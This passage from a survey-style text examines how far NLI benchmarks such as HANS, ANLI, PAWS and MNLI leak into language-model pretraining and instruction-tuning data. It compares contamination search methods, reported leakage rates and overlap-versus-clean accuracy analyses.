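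In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) counted an item as found only if all of its input fields occurred in the same document, a rule better suited to sentence pairs. A web page may well contain the Mora García passage, but it is unlikely to contain the crowd worker's hypothesis too unless it has copied ANLI. Under this rule, about 1.7% of MNLI items are found in C4, instead of 14% or 15%. For RTE, the small NLI set within GLUE, the figure is 0.2%, whereas Dodge and colleagues had found 6.0% of the first sentences and 10.8% of the second.

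The rule ignores the label, because the same label may appear as "entailment" in one file and "0" in another. It also ignores the order of the fields and the distance between them. Elazar and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on exact copies. The rule can over-count when both fields come from the same source. For example, WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, has a rate of 64% in C4, probably because many of its sentence pairs are usage examples from a single dictionary entry. The rule also misses datasets that store premises and hypotheses in separate files, since no single document then contains both.

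### Rates in C4, OSCAR, The Pile and RedPajama

Elazar and colleagues began with PromptSource, a collection of prompts for 279 datasets. They kept the 82 that they could download automatically and that had a test portion and at least two input fields. They searched four corpora. C4 and OSCAR consist of web pages. The Pile, on which EleutherAI trained its GPT-J and Pythia models, mixes many sources. RedPajama is an open imitation of the training data, including code from GitHub, for Meta's first LLaMA models.

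The table gives the percentage of test items found. AdversarialQA consists of questions that people wrote to fool reading-comprehension models, and SQuADShifts contains SQuAD-style questions about passages from new sources. The GLUE diagnostic set contains NLI pairs, each built to test a particular feature of language. WSC273 has 273 sentences from the Winograd Schema Challenge, where a small change in wording changes what a pronoun refers to. SNLI and SICK are NLI sets older than MNLI.

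| Test set | C4 | OSCAR | The Pile | RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Challenge sets** | | | | |
| PAWS (Wikipedia pairs) | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| SQuADShifts (New York Times passages) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| GLUE diagnostic set | 1.99 | 1.45 | 5.07 | 6.16 |
| WSC273 | 29.30 | 30.40 | 32.23 | 58.24 |
| **Ordinary test sets** | | | | |
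| MNLI (same genres as its training data) | 1.65 | 1.77 | 2.17 | 2.26 |
| SNLI | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| BoolQ | 0.00 | 3.05 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| RTE | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 67.47 |
| SICK | 0.31 | 0.18 | 4.79 | 52.61 |

Most test sets were close to absent. For 67 of the 82, the rate stayed below 5% in all four corpora.

PAWS is the best evidence here against a leak. The searches found at most about one PAWS pair in 290. A model that had memorized all of those pairs would gain less than half a point of accuracy, while code-davinci-002 beat the fine-tuned baselines on PAWS by more than 30 points. However, Elazar and colleagues searched for the pairs made from Wikipedia sentences, and code-davinci-002's score came from the pairs made from Quora questions.

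Rates this low may not reflect copying. C4 consists of pages from April 2019, so it can't contain AdversarialQA, which came out in 2020, yet the measured rate there is 0.03%, the same as in the other three corpora. The matches are probably coincidental, which would put the PAWS rates in C4 and OSCAR within the range of noise.

WSC273 shows that challenge sets can leak into pretraining data. The Winograd schemas date from 2012, and people had been quoting them in articles and papers for years before these crawls. WinoGrande, a much larger and later set in the same style, had 0% contamination in all four corpora. A set's age and fame seem to affect leakage more than whether it was built to be hard.

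The leaked share of the ordinary test sets differs sharply between corpora. RTE goes from 0.13% in The Pile to 67% in RedPajama, and COPA, a test of cause and effect, from 1.2% to 100%. These jumps suggest that test sets leak as whole data files, so that a corpus contains either most of a test set or almost none of it. If HANS leaks in the same way, a given model's training data would contain either nearly all of it or nearly none. Whether the model memorised the 28% needed for a leak to explain its HANS result would then depend mainly on how much of the file it retained.

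Because RTE and SICK are ordinary sets, their leaks into RedPajama would make a prompted model look less robust than it is. The effect is less clear for MNLI, the ordinary set paired with HANS. The 2.3% figure for MNLI refers to its official test set, which has no public labels, but researchers often report accuracy on its development set, which has public labels.

ANLI, HANS and the contrast sets are not among the 82 datasets that Elazar and colleagues searched for, so the results do not show whether the corpora contain them.

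### Copies in code repositories

Dodge and colleagues noticed that many of the datasets in GLUE and its harder successor, SuperGLUE, were easy to find on GitHub. They searched for phrases from these copies in the uncleaned crawl behind C4 and read the matching pages. None of the pages was a copy of a dataset. They concluded that the crawl had no labelled copies of the standard classification benchmarks, though a search for selected phrases could have missed some. C4's cleaning would have removed many copies anyway, because it drops every line that doesn't end in punctuation, such as a table row that ends with its label.

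*Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), including 411 billion tokens of code from GitHub. Soldaini and colleagues ran Elazar and colleagues' search on the corpus and found every item of SICK, COPA, the Winograd Schema Challenge and the GLUE diagnostic set, and more than 90% of SNLI. Many of these copies were in the code, because public repositories often include the datasets that their programs use. Soldaini and colleagues left the affected datasets out of their own evaluations.

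The GLUE diagnostic set is the most informative case because it is an NLI challenge set. About 2% of it appears in C4, 6% in RedPajama and 100% in Dolma. A leak of HANS into the training data of a model trained on code is therefore quite plausible, since HANS is on GitHub with its labels. It isn't certain, because RedPajama also includes GitHub code but contains only 1.2% of SNLI. A leak depends on whether the developer selected a repository containing the file.

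Neither search checked for labels. A complete data file normally includes them, but some benchmarks publish their test items without them, and a copy of such a file would be input-only contamination.

### The CONDA database and newer corpora

CONDA, a 2024 workshop on data contamination, set up a public database where anyone can submit evidence of contamination. As of 23 June 2024, it held 566 entries from 23 contributors, covering 91 datasets and 42 corpora or models (Sainz, García-Ferrero et al., 2024, *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task*).

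The report lists PAWS and AdversarialQA as contaminated test sets for C4, OSCAR, The Pile and RedPajama. But it lists any set with contamination above 0%, and that threshold is far too low for these two. PAWS is listed for OSCAR at 0.04%, and AdversarialQA is listed for C4 even though C4 is older than the dataset. The report also assigns the RedPajama entries to the corpus's second version, which has 30 trillion tokens. They probably belong to the first version, because the datasets listed closely match those of Elazar and colleagues, who searched about one trillion tokens.

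The report lists ANLI for only three models, GPT-3, FLAN and GLaM, whose developers had checked their own data for overlap. It does not list HANS or the contrast sets, but it includes only sets with at least one reported hit, so their absence does not show whether anyone had looked for them. The database has stayed open to new entries since then.

Later searches cover far more text. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes from The Pile, DCLM-baseline (a filtered web corpus) and three Common Crawl releases from early 2025, then searched for up to 1,000 test items from each of 24 benchmarks. For ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the share of dirty items was 1.4% in The Pile and 32.6% in DCLM-baseline. For SQuAD, it was 2.8% and 40.1%.

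The two increases mean different things. For reading-comprehension sets such as SQuAD, Xu and colleagues searched only for the passage, and SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia. A high rate for these sets is weak evidence that the questions leaked, just as finding ANLI's Wikipedia premises is weak evidence that ANLI leaked. For question-answering sets, they searched for the question. They also had a language model sort all the dirty items. In 72.5% of those found in The Pile and 82.6% of those found in DCLM-baseline, the question and its correct answer both appeared exactly as in the benchmark. Between 1% and 3% were false alarms.

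Li and colleagues found a similar share for MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Of its 13,987 test items, 4,077 were on pages in Common Crawl, and 3,399 of those came with the answer. Exam questions circulate on quiz and revision sites, where readers go for the answers. NLI pairs have no such audience, so their labels are likely to appear online only in the dataset or in a paper about it. Xu and colleagues traced some matches to papers and blogs that quoted a benchmark item as an example. The Mora García item could leak with its label in the same way.

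None of the 24 benchmarks is an NLI challenge set, but Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, searched for ANLI in the pretraining data of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They found 72% of first-round premises but very few of the longer hypotheses, as one would expect if the corpus contained plenty of Wikipedia text and few or no copies of ANLI.

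None of these searches produced a published contamination rate for HANS or the contrast sets. Searching for them is technically possible, because Xu and colleagues host a public search page for their 46 terabytes of data. A useful search for HANS would have to find both sentences of an example in the same document, ideally with the label beside them.

### Reworded and reformatted copies

All of these rules compare strings, so small changes can defeat them. The ANLI hypothesis spells the editor's name "Garcia", while the Wikipedia passage has "García", so a copy of the hypothesis with the accent added would no longer match exactly. Xu and colleagues' search is also case-sensitive. A copy reworded as "Someone else killed Roberto Javier Mora García" would share no long run of words with the original but would teach a model the same inference.

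Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, proposed a two-step search for reworded copies of test items. The first step uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content, to find the training passages most similar to each test item. The second asks a strong language model, such as GPT-4, whether one text in each pair is a rewording of the other.

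The second step is needed because similar texts can differ in meaning, and PAWS and HANS test whether models recognize such differences. "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors" describe different events, but they have the same words, so their embeddings are likely to be close. An embedding search alone could therefore report a challenge sentence as leaked when the pretraining data contains only a similar sentence with a different meaning.

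In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues applied a similar two-step search to Olmo 3, a later model in the OLMo family. They searched all of the data used after pretraining and a 1% sample of the pretraining data. Every problem in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, had at least one equivalent in the data, as did 76% of the problems from the programming site CodeForces. They then tested how many of these equivalents the usual string rules would have removed. GPT-3's 13-word rule would have removed 6.1% of the CodeForces equivalents and 0.1% of the MBPP ones. No single method would have removed more than 6.5%, and all of them together would have removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

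These numbers probably overstate the problem for NLI. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training problem as equivalent to a test problem if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second, even when the first is more general. Such matches are more likely in code, where thousands of programmers have independently written code to flatten a nested list, than in NLI, where hardly anyone will have independently written a misleading hypothesis about Mora García.

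HANS falls somewhere between the two. Its items come from templates, so anyone could generate new sentences with the same structure and different nouns and verbs. Training a model on such sentences with labels is, strictly speaking, task contamination. It would prepare the model well for the test, but a string search for the test items would not find these sentences.

Filtering also misses exact copies. The Olmo team had removed test data from its training sets, but Spiesberger and colleagues still found at least 49.5% of the test items from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the data from a later training stage. The team has since corrected the error. A developer's statement that it removed test data is therefore weaker evidence than a search that others can repeat.

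### Models with unpublished data

Outsiders cannot run these searches on a closed model's training data. Soldaini and colleagues reviewed what developers had disclosed about their training data. OpenAI did not give the size of GPT-4's corpus. It said the data came from the internet and outside providers, most of it was in English and from before September 2021, and a tiny fraction was GSM8K, a benchmark of maths problems. Anthropic had disclosed almost nothing about Claude's pretraining data. Meta described the sources for the first LLaMA models in some detail but did not release the data.

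Li and colleagues used Bing to look for test questions in Common Crawl without searching its full text. They searched for each question together with its correct answer, then checked whether the matching pages were in Common Crawl's index for the years when the model's developer probably collected data. The index takes up about 2.5 terabytes, whereas Common Crawl adds some 20 terabytes of text every month. To allow for small changes of wording, they counted a page as a match if it scored above 0.75 on METEOR, a measure of word overlap that tolerates different forms of a word.

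This shows that a crawler saved a page with the item on it, but not that the developer kept the page after filtering. It also misses data files that the developer took directly from GitHub, which is the most likely way for HANS to have entered the pretraining data.

Open corpora are the other stand-in, but they can be a poor one. A guess about RTE based on The Pile would have been wrong by a factor of 500 for RedPajama.

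## Scores on overlapping and clean test items

A test item can appear in the training data without raising the model's score. A developer with access to the data and the model can check for an effect by comparing the model's accuracy on items that overlap with the data and items that don't. OpenAI did this for GPT-3 in 2020, after a bug in its filter left some test material in the training text, and other developers copied the method.

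### How the comparison works

GPT-3's developers searched the training data for any run of N consecutive words from a test item, ignoring capitals and punctuation. They chose N based on the length of each dataset's items, using 13 for ANLI. An item with at least one match counted as overlapping, and the remaining items formed the clean subset. The search was deliberately cautious. For example, it covered all of the filtered Common Crawl text, although GPT-3 trained on only 40% of those documents.

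The effect of the overlap on the score is then

estimated gain = accuracy on all items − accuracy on the clean subset.

If the search missed no leaks and the overlapping and clean items are equally hard, the estimated gain equals the inflation caused by memory. For a leak to explain why code-davinci-002 has a smaller gap than RoBERTa on HANS, this gain would have to be 9.7 points. Outsiders can't calculate the actual gain without the training data.

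False matches in the search make the clean subset smaller and its score noisier, but they don't bias the estimate if they fall on items at random. Missed leaks lower the estimate because they leave memorised items in the clean subset, which raises its score.

### ANLI results for GPT-3, FLAN and GLaM

Google repeated the analysis for two of its own models, FLAN and GLaM, using much the same rule. FLAN has 137 billion parameters and had extra training in following written instructions. For GLaM, Google published only the number of overlapping items, not the scores on the clean ones.

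In the table, the standard error is the typical chance error in the accuracy of a clean subset of that size.

| Model and ANLI round | Overlapping items | Accuracy, all items | Accuracy, clean items | Estimated gain | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, round 1 | 200 of 1,000 | 36.8 | 35.9 | +0.9 | 1.7 |
| GPT-3, round 2 | 177 of 1,000 | 34.0 | 35.0 | −1.0 | 1.7 |
| GPT-3, round 3 | 196 of 1,200 | 40.2 | 40.5 | −0.3 | 1.5 |
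| FLAN, round 1 | 986 of 1,000 | 48.1 | 57.1 | −9.0 | 13.4 |
| FLAN, round 2 | 979 of 1,000 | 42.9 | 38.1 | +4.8 | 10.8 |
| FLAN, round 3 | 482 of 1,200 | 44.2 | 45.3 | −1.1 | 1.9 |
| GLaM, round 1 | 962 of 1,000 | | | | |
| GLaM, round 2 | 968 of 1,000 | | | | |
| GLaM, round 3 | 596 of 1,200 | | | | |

FLAN's first-round result is inconclusive because the clean subset has only 14 items. FLAN got eight right, and one more correct answer would have raised its accuracy by seven points. With a standard error of about 13 points, its true accuracy on clean items could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83%. That range is compatible with a large gain from leaked items or with none. The second-round result, based on 21 clean items, is only slightly more precise.

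The third round is much more informative. FLAN got about 42.5% of the overlapping items right and 45.3% of the clean ones, the opposite of what a leak would produce. Random variation could still have masked a small advantage on the overlapping items, but probably no more than about three points. Since 40% of the items overlap, that would have raised the overall score by only about 1.2 points.

GPT-3 also scored about the same on overlapping and clean items. It did better on the overlapping items in the first round (40.5% against 35.9%) and worse in the second (29.4% against 35.0%) and third (38.3% against 40.5%). Each difference has a standard error of about four points, so all three could be due to chance. On the overlapping second-round items, GPT-3 scored below the 33% expected from guessing, so it can't have been recalling many of their labels.

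Overlap varies greatly between models, even though all of them trained on Wikipedia. FLAN's developers suggest that their copy of Wikipedia was newer than GPT-3's and contained more of the passages that ANLI uses. GPT-3's filter may also have removed some of those passages before training, since it worked on part of the data despite the bug.

These results have limited bearing on the dispute over robustness, because early prompted models had no advantage on ANLI that leakage could explain. None of the three developers compared overlapping and clean items on HANS, PAWS or the contrast sets. They did test BoolQ, the ordinary set on which one of the contrast sets is based. GPT-3 scored 75.8% on the 1,955 overlapping questions and 76.3% on the 1,315 clean ones. FLAN scored 76.5% on all the questions and 76.3% on the clean ones. So there is no sign that leaked questions inflated either model's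 score on the ordinary BoolQ set.

### Whether a familiar premise helps

FLAN's developers also looked at which part of each ANLI item had matched. The overlap was in the premise and not the hypothesis in 97.3% of cases in the first round and 98.2% in the second. They argued that these overlaps probably didn't affect the scores, because having read a passage doesn't help a model judge a new sentence about it.

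The percentages could understate leakage, because a 13-word rule can't find a leaked hypothesis as short as the one about Mora García. Better evidence comes from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, who found very few of the longer hypotheses in OLMo's data.

The argument is right that a familiar premise doesn't reveal the label, but it could still change the model's answer, because the passage may have taught the model facts that the hypothesis repeats. McKenna and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, found that models are more likely to predict entailment when the hypothesis is "attested", meaning that their training text supports it. They relied on each model's judgement of whether a hypothesis was attested and did not search the training data.

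On ordinary test items, this pattern might only mean that true hypotheses are more often entailed. To rule that out, McKenna and colleagues kept each hypothesis but replaced its premise with a random one that no longer supported it. A model that used only the given text would then never answer "entailment". The models still gave that answer, and they gave it more often when the hypothesis was attested.

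A model trained on text about Mora García's murder might therefore label "Another individual laid waste to Roberto Javier Mora Garcia" as entailed partly because that text said someone had killed him. The bias would help on this item but hurt on one whose hypothesis states a true fact about him that the premise leaves out, because the correct label would be neutral. If the bias raised accuracy by six points on entailment items and lowered it by six on an equal number of neutral items, the estimated gain would be zero even though the training text had changed many of the answers. Separate scores for each label would reveal this, but the published ANLI comparisons give only overall accuracy.

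This bias has little opportunity to affect scores on HANS, because a sentence such as "The lawyer visited the doctors" doesn't state a fact about particular people that a model could have learned.

### Choosing a threshold for overlap

*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) gives each item a score between 0 and 1, whereas a rule that counts any match treats an item with one familiar phrase like an item copied in full. One version of the score is the share of the item's tokens that belong to a matching run of at least eight tokens. Another counts only the longest match, so that scattered phrases from different documents don't add up to a high score.

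Items above a chosen threshold count as contaminated, and the rest are clean. For each threshold, Singh and colleagues calculated the estimated gain and divided it by its standard error:

z = estimated gain / (σ / √N)

where σ is the standard deviation of the model's scores on the whole test set and N is the number of clean items. They then picked the threshold with the highest z, separately for each model and test set. A high z means that the gain is large compared with the chance error. FLAN's z-scores on ANLI, with every match counted, are about −0.7, 0.4 and −0.6, all well within the range of chance.

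Singh and colleagues applied the method to 13 test sets and seven models from the Llama 1 and Pythia families. They found significant gains on ten of the sets. For the largest Llama model, with 65 billion parameters, the estimated gain was 18 points on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 25 points on Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The Pythia models, which are smaller, gained roughly two to eight points where there was an effect.

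These results cast doubt on earlier findings that overlap hardly matters. Searches for runs longer than eight tokens missed many items on which models did better. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, 67.9% of items had an eight-token match in Llama's data, but only 33.8% had a ten-token match. With the longer runs, the estimated gain for the 65-billion-parameter model never exceeded about four points, but with the best method it was above ten. GPT-3's developers may therefore have missed leaks by using 13-word runs for ANLI.

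None of the 13 sets is an NLI challenge set, and the score is less suited to sentence pairs. Suppose an ANLI premise has 60 tokens and its hypothesis has 10. If the training data contain only the premise, the item scores 60/70, or 86%, while a complete copy scores 100%. Only a threshold above 86% would separate the two cases, and the right threshold would differ from pair to pair because premises and hypotheses vary in length.

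Picking the threshold with the highest z also tends to exaggerate the gain, because trying many thresholds makes a high value more likely to occur by chance. Positive results therefore need some caution. Finding no effect at any threshold is more convincing than finding none at a single threshold, provided that both groups contain enough items.

### Two models trained from scratch

Madaan and colleagues applied this method to NLI, including HANS. They needed models whose training data they could search, so they trained two of their own, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and the same architecture as Meta's Llama 3. They trained each on two trillion tokens from public sources, including web pages, code and reasoning datasets. They scored every test item by the percentage of its tokens that were part of an 8-token sequence also found in the training data, and plotted the estimated gain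 at different thresholds.

They tested all 30,000 HANS items, the development sets of MNLI and SNLI, the 1,200 development items from ANLI's third round, and αNLI, where the model picks the more plausible explanation of two observations. They found virtually no score inflation for either model, though the reasons differed between the sets.

The search found almost no overlap for HANS. Many HANS sentences are too short for an 8-token match, but longer ones would have matched if the training data had contained the complete file. This result is fairly good evidence that the mix did not include HANS. With so little overlap, the study couldn't measure how much a leak of HANS would help.

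The 70-billion-parameter model still tended to improve on HANS as training went on, with a rank correlation of 0.57 between accuracy and amount of training (1 would mean a rise at every step). So a model can get better at HANS with hardly any HANS text in its training data. This supports the view that size and general training contribute to robustness, though it doesn't rule out leaks in other models' training data.

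Large parts of MNLI, SNLI and αNLI overlapped with the pretraining data at low thresholds, probably because their premises are public text, but the overlap did not affect the scores. For MNLI, this is useful evidence about the ordinary score, which is compared with the challenge-set score to measure the robustness gap.

Almost every ANLI item contained at least one matching run. The estimated gain rose sharply at the lowest threshold but moved erratically as more items joined the clean subset. Madaan and colleagues attribute the rise to the tiny number of clean items, the same problem as in FLAN's first two rounds. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when nearly all of a test set overlaps. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) likewise reports that 8-token overlap was so common in MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, that a good estimate was impossible. But a high contamination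 rate doesn't always mean a high gain. An estimated 52% of Natural Questions, a set of search queries with answers, was contaminated, with virtually no effect on scores.

Madaan and colleagues have limited evidence for their conclusion that contamination does not explain high scores on NLI tests. The 8-billion-parameter model never scored above chance on HANS, MNLI or SNLI, so it had no high scores to explain, and the result depends on a single larger model. The paper's high scores come from other models, the released versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral. The researchers did not search those models' training data, which could contain HANS even though the experimental mix did not.

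### Why clean and overlapping items may differ in difficulty

All of these comparisons assume that the model would have done equally well on both groups if it had seen neither. GPT-3's results include several cases where this was probably false. On DROP, a reading-comprehension set, GPT-3 had an F1 of 36.5 on all the questions but 29.5 on the clean ones. The developers checked the matching documents and found only the passages, never the questions and answers. They concluded that the 638 clean questions, out of 9,536, were probably slightly different in kind from the rest.

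Overlapping items can simply be easier than clean ones. On one set of scrambled words, GPT-3 solved 49.8% of the overlapping items and 13.8% of the clean ones. The matches in such word puzzles were mostly trivial cases, such as palindromes, which read the same when reversed, rather than leaked solutions.

ANLI's third round mixes premises from several kinds of sources. A passage copied widely across the web is more likely to overlap with pretraining data than a rare transcript, so the overlapping and clean groups may contain different kinds of writing. Longer premises are also more likely to produce a match, and they may be harder to reason about. If the overlapping items are harder, a leak could raise the model's accuracy on them without making it higher than its accuracy on the clean items.

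Comparing models of different sizes can help show whether a model scores higher on overlapping items because it memorised them or because they are easier. GPT-3's accuracy on PIQA was three points lower on the clean subset, but a model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop. A small model has much less capacity to memorise, so the developers suspected that the overlapping items were easier. Easier items might also explain the gains of more than ten points that Singh and colleagues estimated for PIQA. As they note, their results are correlations, and showing that leaked items caused a gain would require retraining a model without them.

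A control model whose training data predate the test set would be better still. For HANS or PAWS, researchers could measure BERT's accuracy on the items that overlap with a newer model's training data and on those that don't. Any difference would reflect difficulty alone. Subtracting that difference from the newer model's would give a better estimate of the effect of memory, although the same items might not be difficult for both models.

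### Whether ANLI stays hard after a leak

In *A Rose by Any Other Name*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024) used ANLI as an out-of-distribution test, meaning one whose items differ from those a model learned from. They argue that models would struggle with ANLI even if they had seen some of its items in training, because the items were built to exploit weaknesses in reasoning. They also cite ANLI's appearance in the CONDA report as a sign of its difficulty, but that report lists datasets with evidence of contamination, so being listed is not evidence of difficulty.

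The argument works for input-only contamination, where the model still has to work out the answer, but not for input-and-label contamination, where it can recall the answer however hard the item is. Chen and colleagues accept that low scores don't rule out contamination.

Low scores do limit how many answers a model can have remembered. If it guesses among three labels on all the other items, the break-even formula gives the largest possible share:

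*c* = (accuracy − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3).

The limit for GPT-3 is about 5% of the first round, 1% of the second and 10% of the third. For FLAN, which scored higher, it is about 22%, 14% and 16%. These limits would be looser if a model did worse than guessing on the other items, which is possible because the test was designed to mislead models.

For stronger models the limit is too loose to be useful. The largest models that Madaan and colleagues tested scored 70% or lower on ANLI's third round. A model with a score of 70% could have remembered the answers to 55% of the items and guessed the rest.

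## Exposure to training examples of the same task

A model that has never seen an ANLI test item may still have trained on some of ANLI's 162,865 labelled training examples. Searching its training data for test items would not reveal this. Comparing its scores on overlapping and clean items would not reveal it either, because training on these examples could help on both. In the break-even formula, the remembered fraction *c* stays at zero while *a*, the accuracy on items the model has to work out, goes up.

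A RoBERTa model fine-tuned only on MNLI has had no training on ANLI's adversarial hypotheses. If the prompted model has, its lead may come from that training rather than from prompting. Adding PAWS training pairs to BERT's fine-tuning data raised its PAWS accuracy by 52 points, more than code-davinci-002's 34-point lead over BERT.

### Instruction collections that reuse NLI data

Labelled examples reach prompted models mainly through instruction tuning, an extra stage of training on existing datasets rewritten as instructions with answers. To build FLAN, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote 62 datasets, including ANLI, and used at most 30,000 training examples from each (*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*).

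FLAN's published ANLI scores do not benefit from those examples, though. Wei and colleagues trained a separate model for each type of task they tested, leaving out every dataset of that type. For the NLI tests, they also left out the paraphrase datasets. FLAN still beat GPT-3 by a wide margin on ANLI, even though GPT-3 had solved examples in its prompt and FLAN had none. A good ANLI score alone is therefore not a sign of task contamination. However, Wei and colleagues excluded these datasets only from instruction tuning, and FLAN's pretraining text included web pages and code that could have contained labelled NLI data.

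The later Flan 2022 collection has about 15 million examples of 1,836 tasks. It merges the original FLAN data with Super-NaturalInstructions and P3, the source of training data for the T0 models (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023, *The Flan Collection*). It includes RTE and all three rounds of ANLI. Google used the collection to train Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM, so these models have already been trained on ANLI examples even when they are tested on ANLI zero-shot, with no examples in the prompt.

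Longpre and colleagues also measured how much each data source contributed by tuning a T5 model with 3 billion parameters on the whole mixture, then again with one source left out at a time. Their "held-in" score averages eight tasks from the collection, which are the three ANLI rounds, RTE and four question-answering sets. Without the original FLAN data, this score fell from 64.9% to 55.3%. The score on MMLU, a set of exam questions they had kept out of the collection, fell by only 1.6 points. Most of the benefit was therefore specific to tasks the model had been trained on. The held-in drop may even understate that benefit, because the remaining sources could contain some of the same datasets.

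Longpre and colleagues do not mention HANS or PAWS, but they do not list all 1,836 tasks in Flan 2022. The code that generates the collection is public, so anyone can check whether it includes either dataset. Longpre and colleagues also estimate that about 94% of the tasks in OPT-IML, Meta's instruction-tuned version of OPT, are in Flan 2022, so the question of whether HANS or PAWS was in the training data also arises for models from other companies.

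Some developers have since added instruction data to pretraining. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) lists Qwen 1.5 and OLMo 1.7 as examples, citing their developers' statements. A "base" model, one with no separate instruction tuning, may therefore have trained on the task too. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for the later OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, so researchers can check those models directly. They would need to search for ANLI's training examples, because a filter that removes only test items leaves the training examples in place.

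A developer can also steer pretraining towards a task without adding any of its examples. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and keeps the best matches. Even the top-ranked documents have a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to the examples (identical texts would score 1). A search for copied text would find little, even though the developer chose the data to match the benchmark.

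### Datasets from before and after a model's cutoff

Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, looked for the effect of such exposure by comparing when datasets were released with when developers collected each model's training data. A model should not have trained on a dataset released after that collection. They tested five OpenAI models, from the original GPT-3 (davinci) to GPT-3.5-turbo, and seven open models with 6 or 7 billion parameters. Of their 16 classification datasets, nine came from GLUE and SuperGLUE and dated from 2019 or earlier, and the other seven were released between 2021 and 2023.

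Li and Flanigan tested 192 pairs of a model and a dataset. The dataset was older than the model's data cutoff in 136 pairs and newer in 56. For each pair, they checked whether the model beat the majority baseline, the score from always giving the dataset's most common label. Models beat this baseline significantly more often on the older datasets, both with and without examples in the prompt.

The table shows some of the scores, with zero-shot results before the slash and few-shot results after it. The original GPT-3's training data ended in October 2019 and text-davinci-003's in June 2021.

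| Dataset and year | Majority baseline | Original GPT-3 | Text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, NLI (2009) | 52.7 | 29.6 / 50.5 | 83.8 / 85.6 |
| SST-2, sentiment of film reviews (2013) | 50.9 | 0.3 / 91.7 | 73.4 / 78.2 |
| NewsMTSC-MT, sentiment in political news (2021) | 50.7 | 3.3 / 40.0 | 63.8 / 68.4 |
| NLI4Wills, NLI on legal wills (2022) | 55.7 | 17.6 / 47.1 | 33.7 / 28.2 |
| CREPE, questions with false assumptions (2023) | 72.8 | 20.5 / 60.9 | 42.1 / 70.9 |

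Li and Flanigan did not test ANLI or HANS. The most relevant sets they did test are the two other NLI sets, RTE and NLI4Wills. Text-davinci-003 scored more than 30 points above the baseline on RTE and more than 20 points below it on NLI4Wills.

For Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of Meta's LLaMA with further training, they could also search the further training data for direct evidence of exposure. Vicuna's data contained 33 examples that matched RTE's task, and Vicuna beat LLaMA on RTE by 10.6 points. But scores changed even more where the data contained no matching examples. Alpaca gained 24.2 points on CREPE, and Vicuna lost 23.2 points on CB, another small NLI set. The further training evidently changed scores for other reasons as well, so the RTE gain is weak evidence that the 33 examples helped.

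Li and Flanigan tried to extract training examples from every model by asking it to write them out for each task. Text-davinci-001 produced examples for three of the 16 datasets, text-davinci-002 for seven, and text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-turbo for 13 each. Accuracy rose over the same series. However, they counted any example that demonstrated the task, even if it matched nothing in the real dataset. A model that knows what entailment means could invent an RTE-style pair, so a more capable model would pass this test more often and also score higher on the tasks, with or without contamination. The original GPT-3 produced no examples, but it had not been trained to follow instructions and could not respond properly to the request.

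Release dates are also an unreliable guide to whether a model has trained on a dataset. FOMC, a set of central bank statements, was released after OpenAI had collected the models' training data, yet three of the OpenAI models could produce examples of it. Its creators had tested it on GPT-3 models before releasing it, and Li and Flanigan suggest that OpenAI may have trained on the data they submitted. Anyone who tested an OpenAI model on HANS with solved examples in the prompt would likewise have sent OpenAI labelled HANS data.

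### How much the majority-baseline result shows

Excluding the five newer pairs in which a model could produce examples, 51 pairs showed no sign of exposure. The model beat the majority baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of them. Taken at face value, this would mean that early prompted models had almost no ability on tasks they had not seen examples of in training, and that their robustness on challenge sets was probably not real either.

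Many of the failures have a simpler cause, which is that the model did not reply in the expected form. The original GPT-3 scored 0.3% on SST-2 without examples in its prompt, where guessing between the two labels would give about 50%. With examples showing the expected form, it scored 91.7%, so it could clearly judge whether a review was positive. Several open models scored below 5% on the political news sets, probably for the same reason. Going by the cutoff dates, about 30 of the 51 pairs involve these small open models. With examples in the prompt, four of them scored exactly 72.8% on CREPE, the majority baseline, so they probably gave the same answer every time.

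Newer datasets might also just be harder. Li and Flanigan left out tasks known to be difficult for language models, such as the maths problems in GSM8K. On the remaining datasets, they found no relationship between the accuracy of fine-tuned models and a dataset's release year (R² = 0.001, where 1 would be a perfect fit). This is reasonable evidence that the newer datasets are no harder to learn from labelled examples, but they may still be harder to do from an instruction. A fine-tuned model can learn from thousands of examples what counts as a "hawkish" statement in FOMC, while a prompted model has to infer it from a sentence or two.

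Li and Flanigan also report that performance rose on the older datasets and fell on the newer ones between text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, which a general improvement in following instructions would not explain. Their detailed scores show this pattern only for zero-shot prompts, where accuracy fell on five of the seven newer datasets. With examples in the prompt, accuracy rose on five of the seven.

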